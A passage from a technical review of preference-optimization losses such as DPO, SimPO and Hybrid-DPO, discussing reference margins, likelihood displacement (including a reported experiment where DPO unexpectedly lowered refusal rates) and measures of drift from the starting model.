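The low loss thresholds alone don't show how much the reference slows training. Without a reference, the threshold is 0.69 in every row, but the policy still has to move its margin by the same 5, 10, 40 or 80 nats. The reference makes this slower because DPO's gradient weight shrinks as the margin rises. At $\beta=0.01$ the weight shrinks much less, and a pair with a margin of −40 needs only about 1.2 times as many updates with DPO as without a reference. Liu, Liu and Cohan got their best Mistral 7B result at that value, so for some well-tuned DPO runs the offset adds only a small part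 of the difficulty of correcting the ranking.

Removing the reference therefore takes the starting model's ranking out of the objective, but the policy still begins with that model's margins, and a short run may leave many of them negative.

Meng and colleagues found that among the UltraFeedback pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly after training, the policy's average log-probability ranked almost half wrongly. The two measures can disagree so often because the implicit reward is zero for every response at the start of training. A small shift toward the preferred response is enough to rank a pair correctly by implicit reward, but ranking it correctly by probability may require a much larger shift if the starting model gave the other response a much higher probability.

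SimPO uses average log-probability as its reward, so by definition the two can't rank a pair of responses differently. SimPO can still rank a pair incorrectly, but its reward agreed with the labels on held-out pairs more often than DPO's implicit reward did, even though SimPO had to overcome the starting model's wrong rankings.

### Premature satisfaction

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, focus on pairs with a negative reference margin, on which they call the reference "pessimistic". DPO's gradient weight starts to fall as soon as the policy's margin rises above the reference's, even if the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. They call this premature satisfaction.

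Suppose the reference margin is −40, the policy has reached −10, and $\beta=0.1$. DPO weights the pair by $\sigma(-0.1\times30)\approx0.05$, so the pair has little further effect on training, although the rejected response is still about 22,000 times as likely as the preferred one. Without the reference margin, the weight would be $\sigma(0.1\times10)\approx0.73$. The difference is smaller at $\beta=0.01$, where the weights are 0.43 and 0.52.

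A better reference reduces the problem only slightly. Yuan and colleagues calculated reference margins on UltraFeedback for three versions of Llama 3 8B: the pretrained base model, an SFT model and a model trained with SimPO. Even with the SimPO model as the reference, about 45% of the margins were negative.

Their method, Hybrid-DPO, replaces negative offsets with zero:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta-\max\{0,\,m_{\mathrm{ref}}\})\big)$$

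This loss is the same as DPO's when the reference margin is positive and the same as one without a reference when the margin is negative. Yuan and colleagues abbreviate Hybrid-DPO as HyPO, but it is not the HyPO that Song and colleagues proposed in 2024. Hybrid-DPO has no KL penalty and generates no responses during training.

The gradient suggests that positive offsets make training push harder on a pair, whereas Yuan and colleagues argue that they keep the policy stable. For a pair with a reference margin of +40, DPO and Hybrid-DPO start with a weight of one half at $\beta=0.1$, while a loss with no reference would start at 0.02 because the policy already ranks the pair correctly. At any given policy margin, Hybrid-DPO's weight is at least as large as that of DPO or the loss without a reference, so if the method works well, it isn't because it holds the policy back.

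In the cleanest test, the researchers trained the same Llama 3 8B SFT checkpoint with DPO and with Hybrid-DPO, using identical settings. The policy ranked 55.9% of evaluation pairs correctly after DPO and 60.4% after Hybrid-DPO. On AlpacaEval 2 prompts, Hybrid-DPO's answers beat DPO's 55.9% of the time. So the clipped offset helps, but the Hybrid-DPO policy still ranked about 40% of the evaluation pairs wrongly.

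The main results come from a stronger version that uses a SimPO-trained model as the reference and subtracts an extra margin of 10 from every pair. The first score in each cell is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and the second is the win rate on Arena-Hard.

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | Hybrid-DPO, full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 22.6 / 7.9 | 27.3 / 11.2 | 32.8 / 13.9 |
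| Mistral-Instruct | 35.1 / 15.4 | 38.4 / 20.5 | 38.9 / 25.2 |
| Llama-3-Base | 24.3 / 23.0 | 30.7 / 30.1 | 34.7 / 33.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.9 / 31.5 | 46.0 / 32.1 | 49.5 / 35.2 |

Yuan and colleagues summarize this as an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO. The figure averages the percentage gains on twelve scores (these eight and four raw win rates), and low starting scores inflate it. The rise from 7.9 to 13.9, for example, counts as 76%. The average absolute gain is 8.9 points. In the ablation on the two Llama models, the clipped offset alone appears to account for slightly more than half of the gain. Averaged over length-controlled and raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2, DPO scored 32.1, the version with only the clip about 36.8, and the full version 41.0. The full version also requires a separate SimPO run to produce the reference, although the clip adds almost no training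 time.

Yuan and colleagues use total log-probabilities, so a reference margin can be negative, making the reference seem pessimistic, just because the preferred response is longer. Hybrid-DPO then removes the offset that would have canceled the length difference, but it keeps the offset when the preferred response is shorter. This should favor longer answers. The Mistral-Instruct scores fit this prediction, as Hybrid-DPO's raw win rate was 47.9%, 9 points above its length-controlled rate, while DPO's raw rate was 4 points below its length-controlled rate. In the other three setups, however, Hybrid-DPO's raw rate was lower than its length-controlled rate.

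### Better rankings and better answers

Yuan and colleagues describe ranking accuracy as closely aligned with performance at inference, when the model generates answers without a reference. But a deployed model writes its own responses instead of choosing between two from a dataset.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* tests the connection between ranking accuracy and win rate by tracking both in Pythia 2.8B through an epoch of DPO. GPT-4 judged the win rate on 500 responses. At first, both measures rose. Once the model's parameters had moved further from their starting values, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving. The researchers also trained separate models with DPO's offset multiplied by factors between 0 and 2. Accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction only at factors of 1.25 and above, where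 the reference had more influence than in ordinary DPO.

Meng and colleagues saw a similar mismatch between ranking accuracy and answer quality in SimPO. As they raised the target margin $\gamma$, the reward ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but the AlpacaEval 2 score rose and then fell. A loss that corrects more of the starting model's rankings may therefore produce worse answers, so Hybrid-DPO's win rates are better evidence for it than its ranking accuracy.

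### Adaptive margins and guiding references

Some methods keep a reference but change how it affects each pair. α-DPO, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *α-DPO*, propose, starts from SimPO's loss but replaces the fixed target margin $\gamma$ with

$$\gamma+\alpha M^*$$

Here $M^*$ is $\beta(m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}})$, rescaled to mean zero and standard deviation one over the training data. With $\alpha=0$ the method is SimPO. The gradient calculation treats the target as a constant, so the policy can't lower its loss by changing the target.

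Wu and colleagues compare α-DPO with $\alpha=1$ to DPO, but a negative reference margin strengthens the training signal in α-DPO instead of weakening it as in DPO. Suppose the policy's margin is −10 on two pairs, with reference margins of −40 and +20. At $\beta=0.1$, DPO gives the first pair a weight of 0.05, because the policy's margin is already 30 nats above the reference's, and the second a weight of 0.95. α-DPO sets a higher target for the first pair, so it gives that pair more weight when the per-token margins are equal. If training starts from the reference model, the policy and reference margins are equal at first, and the reference has no influence until the policy changes.

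Wu and colleagues report better results than DPO and SimPO on Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Their best 8B model reached a length-controlled win rate of 58.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and 35.7% on Arena-Hard. These scores support the method as a whole but don't show whether weaker inheritance caused the gain.

*Pre-DPO* trains twice from the same starting model and uses the policy from the first run as the reference for the second, which changes the weights differently. Suppose the original model has a margin of −40 on each of two pairs, and the first run moves one margin to −10 and the other to −60. At $\beta=0.1$, the second run starts with a weight of 0.95 on the pair that improved and 0.12 on the pair that got worse. Hybrid-DPO with the original model as reference would give both pairs a weight of 0.98.

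On Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B, Pre-DPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score by 2.5 points on average and the Arena-Hard score by 2.6, but it requires a second training run. Both Pre-DPO and Hybrid-DPO improve results, even though Pre-DPO reduces the weight on some wrongly ranked pairs and Hybrid-DPO increases it, so correcting every ranking is evidently not the only way to get better answers.

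### When the label is wrong

The starting model's ranking is sometimes better than the label. If every pair were equally hard and labelers judged independently, the 73% agreement rate among Ouyang and colleagues' labelers would mean that roughly one label in six goes against the majority view. If the reference margin on such a pair is −40, DPO limits the harm because its weight on the pair falls as the policy moves toward the label. By the time the policy's margin reaches −10, Hybrid-DPO's weight is about 15 times as large as DPO's, so it trains the policy more strongly toward the wrong ranking.

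The difference remains when labelers openly disagree. Suppose the reference margin of response A over response B is +40 and labelers are evenly split. The optimal margin is 40 under DPO, zero under a loss without a reference, and 20 under Hybrid-DPO, which keeps the reference offset for the votes for A and drops it for the votes for B.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify noise when the reference correctly disagrees with a wrong label, but they didn't test this. Some indirect evidence suggests that difficult pairs have less reliable labels. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reports, from a reading of examples in HH-RLHF, that the pairs that were easy to learn generally had clearer labels. However, the hard pairs were also much longer, and length alone can produce a large margin.

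The protection the reference offers depends on how well its rankings track quality. On HH-RLHF, the average log-probabilities of the starting models agree with the labels only about half the time, so a disagreement gives little reason to suspect the label. On Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise, a dataset of model-written answers, agreement for several 7B models is about 94%, so a disagreement is a stronger reason to suspect the label. Meng and colleagues suggest that a strict constraint may not help when the reference is weak, because on Mistral-Base a smaller $\beta$ could improve AlpacaEval 2 scores despite a higher KL divergence.

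## Why preferred responses lose probability

Preference training often makes the preferred responses in its dataset less likely. The loss still falls, because the rejected responses lose even more probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, and define it as a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred responses over training even though the loss has fallen. The displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

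### What a loss on margins allows

Suppose training lowers a preferred response's log-probability from −120 to −140 and the rejected one's from −110 to −160. The margin between them rises from −10 to 20. With the starting model as the reference and $\beta=0.1$, DPO's loss on the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.05. CPO's sigmoid term, which has no reference, falls from 1.31 to 0.13. If both responses have 200 tokens, SimPO's loss at $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$ falls from 1.39 to 1.17. In all three losses, the preferred response's probability matters only relative to the rejected one's. Both responses lose probability to text outside the pair, as in the earlier example of two policies with equal losses.

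This shows that the loss permits a fall, but DPO's gradient includes a push that raises the preferred response, so something has to outweigh it. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, the directions in parameter space that raise each one fastest. A small step of plain gradient descent on one pair moves the parameters along $g_w-g_l$, so that

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\;\propto\;\lVert g_w\rVert^2-g_w\cdot g_l$$

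The first term comes from raising the preferred response. The second is a side effect of lowering the rejected one, and it pushes the preferred response's probability down when the two gradients point in similar directions. The preferred response loses probability overall exactly when $g_w\cdot g_l$ is larger than $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$.

For example, let $\lVert g_w\rVert^2=4$, $\lVert g_l\rVert^2=16$ and $g_w\cdot g_l=6$. The preferred response's log-probability then changes by −2 units and the rejected one's by −10, so the margin grows by 8. If $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ were also 4, the dot product could not exceed 4, and the preferred response's log-probability could not fall. Displacement on a single pair therefore requires the rejected response to have the longer gradient, which is more likely if that response is long or contains many improbable tokens.

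### One prompt, one token

Earlier work had attributed displacement to complications of ordinary training, such as having to fit many examples with limited model capacity. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications. They asked models whether they would say a certain statement, a question answered with one token, such as Yes, No or Never. After a brief SFT stage, they trained each model with DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt with a single pair of tokens. They repeated this ten times per pair with different prompts and kept the runs in which the loss fell at every step.

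The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs. The last column gives the average change in that probability from the start of DPO to step 100 in the runs with SFT. A dash means that, in most or all runs, the preferred token was no longer among the three tokens whose probability had risen most by step 100.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall, with SFT | Largest fall, without SFT | Start to step 100, with SFT |
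|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | 0.89 to 0.74 | +0.18 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | 0.98 to 0.85 | – |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | 0.86 to 0.28 | +0.71 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | 0.46 to 0.36 | +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | 0.94 to 0.10 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | 0.99 to 0.00 | +0.86 |

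With SFT, the falls are large, ranging from 0.21 to 0.96, but the last column shows that in four of the six cases the preferred token ended well above its starting probability. Either it rose steeply in the first few steps before falling, or it fell and then recovered. The paper defines displacement by comparing the start of training with the end, and by that definition these four cases show none on average.

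Training a model to prefer No over Never can raise the probability of Yes. In OLMo-1B, Yes had gained probability by step 5 in all eight runs that Razin and colleagues kept, with an average gain of 0.40. By step 25, Yes was no longer among the top three gainers, and nearly all the gains were in "no" and "No" with a space in front, which are separate tokens with the same meaning. In Gemma-2B after SFT, affirmative tokens were among the top gainers in only a few runs. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer Sure over Yes, tokens such as Perhaps, Maybe, Never and No each rose sharply in one run of five.

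So the catastrophic phase was short, at least when training continued on the same prompt. But an ordinary run visits each pair only once or a few times, so it could stop during such a phase. In OLMo-1B, the phase lasted longer with IPO than with DPO. The probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.50 at step 25, before probability moved to variants of "No". In the other two models, IPO caused much smaller falls in probability than DPO, between 0.01 and 0.25.

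### Why No over Never can mean Yes

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding $h$. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length, its unembedding $W_z$. The token's score, or logit, is the dot product $W_z\cdot h$, and the softmax function converts all the scores into probabilities.

Training the model to prefer No over Never moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}}-W_{\text{Never}}$. Because the two tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction cancels much of what they share, including their negativity. The remaining direction mostly reflects their other differences, and other tokens may match it better than No does. The table shows this with a made-up two-dimensional example. The difference between the first two unembeddings is (−0.5, 1), and the last column gives the probabilities after adding it to $h$.

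| Token | Unembedding | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 0.5) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Never | (1.5, −0.5) | 0.10 | −1.25 | 0.02 |
| Yes | (−1, 0.5) | 0.30 | +1 | 0.56 |

Training raises the odds of "No" over "Never" from 6 to about 21, which lowers the loss. But "Yes", which was not in the preference pair, becomes the most likely answer.

The example keeps the unembeddings fixed, but training also changes them. It adds a multiple of $h$ to the preferred token's unembedding and subtracts it from the rejected token's. This change always raises the preferred token's probability, so displacement occurs only when the movement of $h$ outweighs it. Razin and colleagues prove a formula for the net effect, assuming very small training steps and treating hidden embeddings as directly trainable, a common simplification. The two quantities that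 lower the preferred token's probability are the dot product of the preferred and rejected tokens' unembeddings, and the extent to which the unembeddings of other already likely tokens align with the difference between those two.

In all six cases, the difference vector had a larger component perpendicular to the preferred token's unembedding than along it. For No over Never in Gemma-2B, the perpendicular component was 3.14 and the parallel one was 0.16. This explains how probability can go to tokens unrelated to the preferred one, but it doesn't predict how much, since the preferred token's probability fell least in that case.

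The formula also helps explain why the preferred token's probability often rises before it falls. Once that probability is close to 1, the token's own gradient is close to zero, so it barely offsets the decrease caused by pushing the rejected token down.

When there is more than one training example, training on one can lower the probability of the preferred response to another. Suppose the preferred response to one prompt is "No", and for a second prompt "Certainly" is preferred to "Maybe". The theory predicts that training on the second pair will usually lower the probability of "No" on the first prompt if "Certainly" is already more likely than "Maybe" there, even though the two examples don't contradict each other.

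### A score for troublesome pairs

For whole responses, the hidden embeddings at every token matter too. Razin and colleagues derive a score from this, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). With $H_w$ and $H_l$ for the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the preferred and the rejected response, it is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

The CHES formula has the same form as the condition for displacement, but it uses summed embeddings instead of gradients, so it needs only one forward pass per response. The exact theory multiplies each dot product between embeddings by a coefficient that can be positive or negative. CHES sets all of these coefficients to one. This is a rough approximation, since on average only about 69% of them were positive in the models and datasets tested.

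To test the score, they ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES, selected five groups of 512 pairs ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained each model on each group separately. Preferred responses lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores, and gained log-probability in the groups with low scores. Ranking pairs by edit distance (the number of changes that turn one text into the other) or by the similarity of the last hidden embeddings showed no such pattern. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO.

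CHES partly measures length. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the dot products between embeddings are positive, so a longer response has a larger embedding sum. If every dot product were 1, a preferred response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 300 would score $100\times300-100^2=20{,}000$. With the lengths swapped, the score would be −60,000. One of the lowest-scoring pairs for Llama-3-8B has a 508-token crab bisque recipe as its preferred response and a 16-token fragment as the rejected one. Length difference alone might predict displacement fairly well, and edit distance is not a good proxy for length difference. To filter data, the researchers switched to a version of CHES that averages embeddings instead of summing them.

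### Training to refuse, and the opposite result

The same paper describes a case in which displacement did damage. Razin and colleagues tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more of them. Each model generated two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals became the preferred responses. If both responses had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one.

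After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. In one example, Llama had twice declined to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but wrote it after training. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and usefulness doesn't explain these drops.

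The preference pairs caused this, since both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. On such pairs, DPO learns to prefer one refusal to another, much as it does with "No" over "Never", and lowering the probability of the rejected refusal can lower the probability of refusals in general. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of two compliant answers.

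The researchers tried three remedies. The table gives the average change in the preferred responses' log-probability.

| Training | Llama | Gemma | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −48.1 | −59.2 | fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +28.6 | +20.2 | did not fall |
| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES | −27.7 | −45.7 | rose more than with the SFT term |
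| DPO on human-labeled pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer | +24.9 | +54.6 | did not fall |

Filtering worked better than the SFT term even though the preferred responses still lost probability, probably because the filtered set favors pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer. Training on such a pair lowers compliance, and the probability lost by the preferred refusal can go to other refusals. The SFT term protects the particular refusals in the dataset but leaves the uninformative pairs in place. A preferred response's log-probability is therefore a poor measure of harm. For Gemma, it fell by 46 nats in the run that made the model safer and by 59 nats in the run that made it less safe.

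The lengths of the runs complicate the comparison. The full training set had about 370 pairs, or roughly 12 updates at a batch size of 32, while the filtered set had about 18 pairs, less than one batch. A shorter run could explain why refusals didn't fall, though not why they rose, and keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results. Training on a random 5% of the pairs would separate the effect of run length from that of filtering. The learning rate for the full set was also high, at $5\times10^{-6}$, because the researchers chose the largest rate that still lowered the loss. This was ten times the starting rate in Afanasyev and Iov's DPO runs. Training on the human-labeled pairs used a rate of only $10^{-6}$, which makes their result look somewhat better than it would in a matched comparison.

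### Competing explanations

**Near-identical pairs.** *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) argued that displacement comes from pairs that differ in only a few tokens, and showed the effect in controlled settings. UltraFeedback does contain near-identical pairs. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) quotes one in which both responses are the single word "Female". That pair is harmless by itself, because identical responses have identical gradients, which cancel. Pairs that differ slightly can cause displacement, but the single-token runs show that it doesn't require long responses with shared text. The *Smaug* account also predicts that pairs with a small edit distance should lose the most probability, and edit distance failed to predict displacement on UltraFeedback.

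**Earlier fine-tuning on the preferred responses.** Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From $r$ to $Q^*$*, suggested that the SFT stage is responsible. If SFT has already made the preferred responses as likely as it can, further training can only lower their probability. Displacement should then disappear without SFT, but it still occurred in the single-token runs. The largest fall without SFT was smaller than with it for OLMo-1B, but larger for two of the other pairs. SFT on the preferred responses is therefore not a necessary cause, though it may still contribute.

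Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, argued that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises the probability of preferred ones. The loss depends on the logarithms of the two probabilities. If the rejected response has a probability of 0.01 and the preferred one 0.1, subtracting 0.001 from the rejected response's probability changes the margin about ten times as much as adding 0.001 to the preferred one's. This predicts that the preferred response's probability will grow slowly, but it will fall only if the two responses also share parameters. The single-token runs do not test this explanation.

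Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied **squeezing**, in which training pushes down an already unlikely response and most of the freed probability goes to whatever is already most likely. For example, four tokens might have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, where the second is the preferred token and the last is the rejected one. A unit step that only lowers the rejected token raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities. The leading token's probability rises to 0.80, and the preferred token's falls to 0.14.

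DPO, however, also pushes the preferred token up. With both pushes, the preferred logit rises by 1, the rejected one falls by 1, and the others don't change, so the preferred token's probability ends at 0.41. Ren and Sutherland identified the squeezing effect for one prompt with single-token responses and a fixed hidden embedding. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token's probability can never fall in that setting, so squeezing alone doesn't explain displacement. It may still matter in longer responses, because after the first token on which the two responses differ, each has its own context, and the upward push on the preferred response no longer cancels the squeeze at the same position.

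The single-token runs also show that displacement does not require limited model capacity or conflict between training examples, since it occurred in a model with 8 billion parameters trained on one example. Neither result shows what causes most of the displacement in an ordinary run, where all of these factors can occur together.

### With and without a reference

The reference model affects only a pair's gradient weight, not $g_w$ or $g_l$, so it can't change whether a step on a single pair raises or lowers the preferred response's probability. Over a whole dataset, it changes how much each pair counts, which could reduce or worsen displacement.

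SimPO's length normalization affects displacement more than its lack of a reference does. In an appendix, Razin and colleagues extend their theory to losses that weight the two responses differently. SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length, so a shorter preferred response gets more weight than the rejected one, which counteracts displacement. If the rejected response has 300 tokens and the preferred one 150, the side effect has to be twice as strong as in DPO to lower the preferred response's probability. With the lengths swapped, it needs to be only half as strong. The pairs that cause the most displacement have high CHES scores, and most of these have long rejected responses, so SimPO should help most on them. This prediction comes from theory, and the paper doesn't test it with SimPO runs.

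Meng and colleagues found that raising SimPO's target margin, $\gamma$, lowered the average log-likelihood of the preferred responses. A larger margin keeps the gradient strong for longer, so the policy moves further in a direction that may lower the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses.

### Remedies in the loss

Several methods change the balance between the two pushes. In the table, $n_w$ and $n_l$ are the numbers of tokens in the preferred and rejected responses, and $s$ is $\beta$ times DPO's gradient weight on the pair. The right-hand column gives the value that $g_w\cdot g_l$ must exceed for the preferred response to lose probability.

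| Loss | Threshold for a fall |
|---|---|
| DPO, with or without its reference | $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ |
| SimPO | $(n_l/n_w)\,\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ |
| DPO with an SFT term of weight $\lambda$ | $(1+\lambda/s)\,\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ |
| DPOP, while the preferred response is below its reference probability | $(1+\lambda)\,\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ |
| DPO-Shift | $(1/f)\,\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ |

Adding an SFT term is the bluntest of these remedies. At $\beta=0.1$, $s$ starts at 0.05, so a $\lambda$ of 0.1 triples the threshold, and the threshold grows as the weight on the pair shrinks. In the refusal experiment, the SFT term reversed the fall in log-probability, but the earlier results for SimPO and ORPO suggest that it can also dominate training.

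DPOP, short for DPO-Positive, is the method that Pal and colleagues proposed. It subtracts a penalty inside DPO's sigmoid:

$$\beta\lambda\,\max\!\left(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)$$

DPOP's penalty is zero when the preferred response is at least as likely under the policy as under the reference, and it grows as the response's probability falls below that level. DPO needs only the reference's margin for each pair, but DPOP also needs the reference's log-probability for the preferred response. Razin and colleagues show theoretically why extra weight on the preferred response helps, but their experiments don't include DPOP.

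DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1. DPO's loss doesn't change if both log-probabilities fall by 50 nats. In DPO-Shift with $f=0.95$ and $\beta=0.1$, the same fall lowers the argument of the sigmoid by 0.25, which raises the loss. Yang and colleagues calculated the effect of one training step for Llama 3 8B after SFT, on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. In 71.4% of the pairs $g_w\cdot g_l$ was positive, so pushing the rejected response down less would leave the preferred one more likely than under DPO. DPO lowers the preferred response's probability only when the dot product exceeds $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, so 71.4% is not the share of pairs in which that happens.

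The drawback is a smaller gap between the two implicit rewards. In 81.7% of the pairs, a DPO-Shift step would widen the gap less than a DPO step would. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend values of $f$ close to 1, either fixed or changing linearly during training. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B and report that DPO-Shift raised the preferred responses' probability relative to DPO, with little loss of ranking accuracy when $f$ was close to 1. They also report that DPO-Shift could beat DPO on MT-Bench and consistently did so in direct comparisons of answers. In their DPO runs, the average log-probability of preferred responses fell on test data too, so displacement isn't limited to the training pairs.

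SLIME, from Afanasyev and Iov, has no reference model and uses three loss terms meant to replace its stabilizing effect. An SFT term raises the probability of the preferred response. A second term penalizes tokens in the rejected response whose probability is very low, on the reasoning that rejected text is often fluent and partly correct. At the paper's settings, this penalty is about 0.04 for a token with a probability of 0.29 and about 2.8 for one with a probability of 0.007. The last term widens the margin between the two responses but stops completely once their average log-probabilities differ by 1.5 nats per token.

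The first score in each cell is from MT-Bench and the second from Arena-Hard.

| Starting model | SFT only | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.56 / 7.5 | 4.92 / 11.1 | 4.22 / 7.6 | 5.49 / 9.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.40 / 32.1 | 5.30 / 39.0 | 5.72 / 25.8 | 5.93 / 39.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.71 / 7.6 | 5.15 / 11.8 | 5.03 / 0.7 | 6.15 / 13.1 |

SLIME has the best MT-Bench score on all three models. On Arena-Hard, its differences from DPO are about as large as the margins of error. On Gemma, removing the SFT term cut the MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, which erased almost all of its lead over DPO. Removing the penalty on rejected tokens cut the score to 5.74.

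Afanasyev and Iov take SimPO's collapse to 0.7 on Gemma as evidence that it "unlearns" good responses. They report benchmark scores but no likelihoods for the preferred responses, so the results don't show that displacement caused the collapse or that SLIME prevented it. Poor tuning could also explain the collapse, because their SimPO runs used a $\gamma$ of 0.2, below the range Meng and colleagues recommend.

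### How much decline to expect

Some decline follows from arithmetic. If responses come from the reference model, the average change in their log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

and this can never be positive. When the starting model writes both responses in each pair, as in the refusal experiment, the identity applies to preferred and rejected responses taken together. On new samples, the preferred ones can gain 10 nats on average only if the rejected ones lose at least 10. If SFT has fitted the model closely to the preferred responses, the identity applies approximately to them alone, and any later change to the policy will tend to lower them. This supports the view in *From $r$ to $Q^*$* that a decline after SFT is normal.

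A drop in the probability of one preferred response may also matter very little. The policy will almost never produce that response, whether its probability is $10^{-60}$ or $10^{-80}$. There may be countless other good answers to the same prompt, and a policy that has learned what labelers like should sometimes move to answers better than any in the dataset. Razin and colleagues accept that DPO's success in general instruction following suggests displacement is often benign there. They expect more harm on mathematics problems, where few responses are correct and nearly any displacement leads to a wrong one.

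These arguments explain why the probability of preferred responses can fall without harm, but they don't guarantee that it moves to other acceptable responses. In the refusal experiment, many other refusals would have been acceptable, but Llama shifted to compliance. Its loss and the log-probability of its preferred responses both fell during training, as they do in many successful runs. The researchers could see the damage only when they sampled new responses and counted the refusals.

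## Drift away from the responses in the training data

A preference loss can fall by the same amount whether the policy moves a little or a lot from the starting model, so researchers have to measure the distance separately. Some compare the two models' log-probabilities on held-out preferred responses. Others compare them on new responses that the policy generates, which gives the reverse KL divergence. Still others ignore probabilities and have people or a judge model rate the policy's responses.

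### Why the measurements disagree

Suppose that after training, a policy gives one particular meaningless response to a prompt with probability $q$, while the other responses keep their old probabilities relative to one another. The starting model gave the meaningless response a probability of $10^{-60}$.

| Share of meaningless responses ($q$) | Fall in each preferred response's log-probability | Reverse KL on the policy's own samples |
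|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 nats | 13 nats |
| 50% | 0.69 nats | 68 nats |
| 90% | 2.3 nats | 124 nats |

When a new response gains probability, each preferred response loses only its share of that gain. Even if the policy writes nonsense nine times out of ten, the log-probability of each preferred response has fallen by 2.3 nats, which is little for log-probabilities in the hundreds. Where the lost probability went can be found by examining the policy's own samples, which include the nonsense, but not by scoring held-out responses.

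The average log-ratio on preferred responses isn't a KL divergence, because these responses often come from other models or are the best of several samples. If half of them gain 20 nats of log-probability and the other half lose 20, the average is zero even though the policy has changed a lot.

The reverse KL divergence doesn't measure quality, so the numbers in the table would be the same if the new response in the example were an excellent answer. Ratings of the policy's responses do measure quality, but they depend on the judge, and many judges favor long answers.

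### SimPO's divergence on preferred responses

Meng and colleagues used the first of these measurements to compare DPO and SimPO. They trained Mistral-Base policies at several values of $\beta$ and measured each policy's divergence from the starting model on held-out preferred responses. They describe SimPO's divergence as "reasonably small", although its loss does not include the starting model. Raising $\beta$ lowered the divergence for both methods, but DPO's fell more sharply at high values.

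The two losses may explain this difference. At a very large $\beta$, DPO's gradient weight on a pair vanishes once the policy's margin rises slightly above the reference's, so the policy can stay close to the starting model on every pair. SimPO's weight vanishes only once the policy ranks the pair correctly. If the starting model's log-probability per token is 0.2 nats lower for the preferred response than for the rejected one, SimPO has to close that gap at any $\beta$. For responses of 200 tokens, this requires the margin to change by 40 nats.

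A smaller divergence doesn't always go with better answers, as the earlier results for Mistral-Base showed. In some other settings, such as Llama-3-Instruct, a $\beta$ as high as 10 worked better.

This comparison shows that SimPO can leave held-out preferred responses about as likely as before, but not that the trained model's own responses stay close to what the starting model would write. In the Mistral-Base setup, other models wrote the responses in the pairs, so the measurement covers text that the policy might rarely produce. It therefore can't rule out the degeneration that Meng and colleagues warn is possible in principle. When they removed length normalization, the model did write long, repetitive text.

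### DPO and unseen responses

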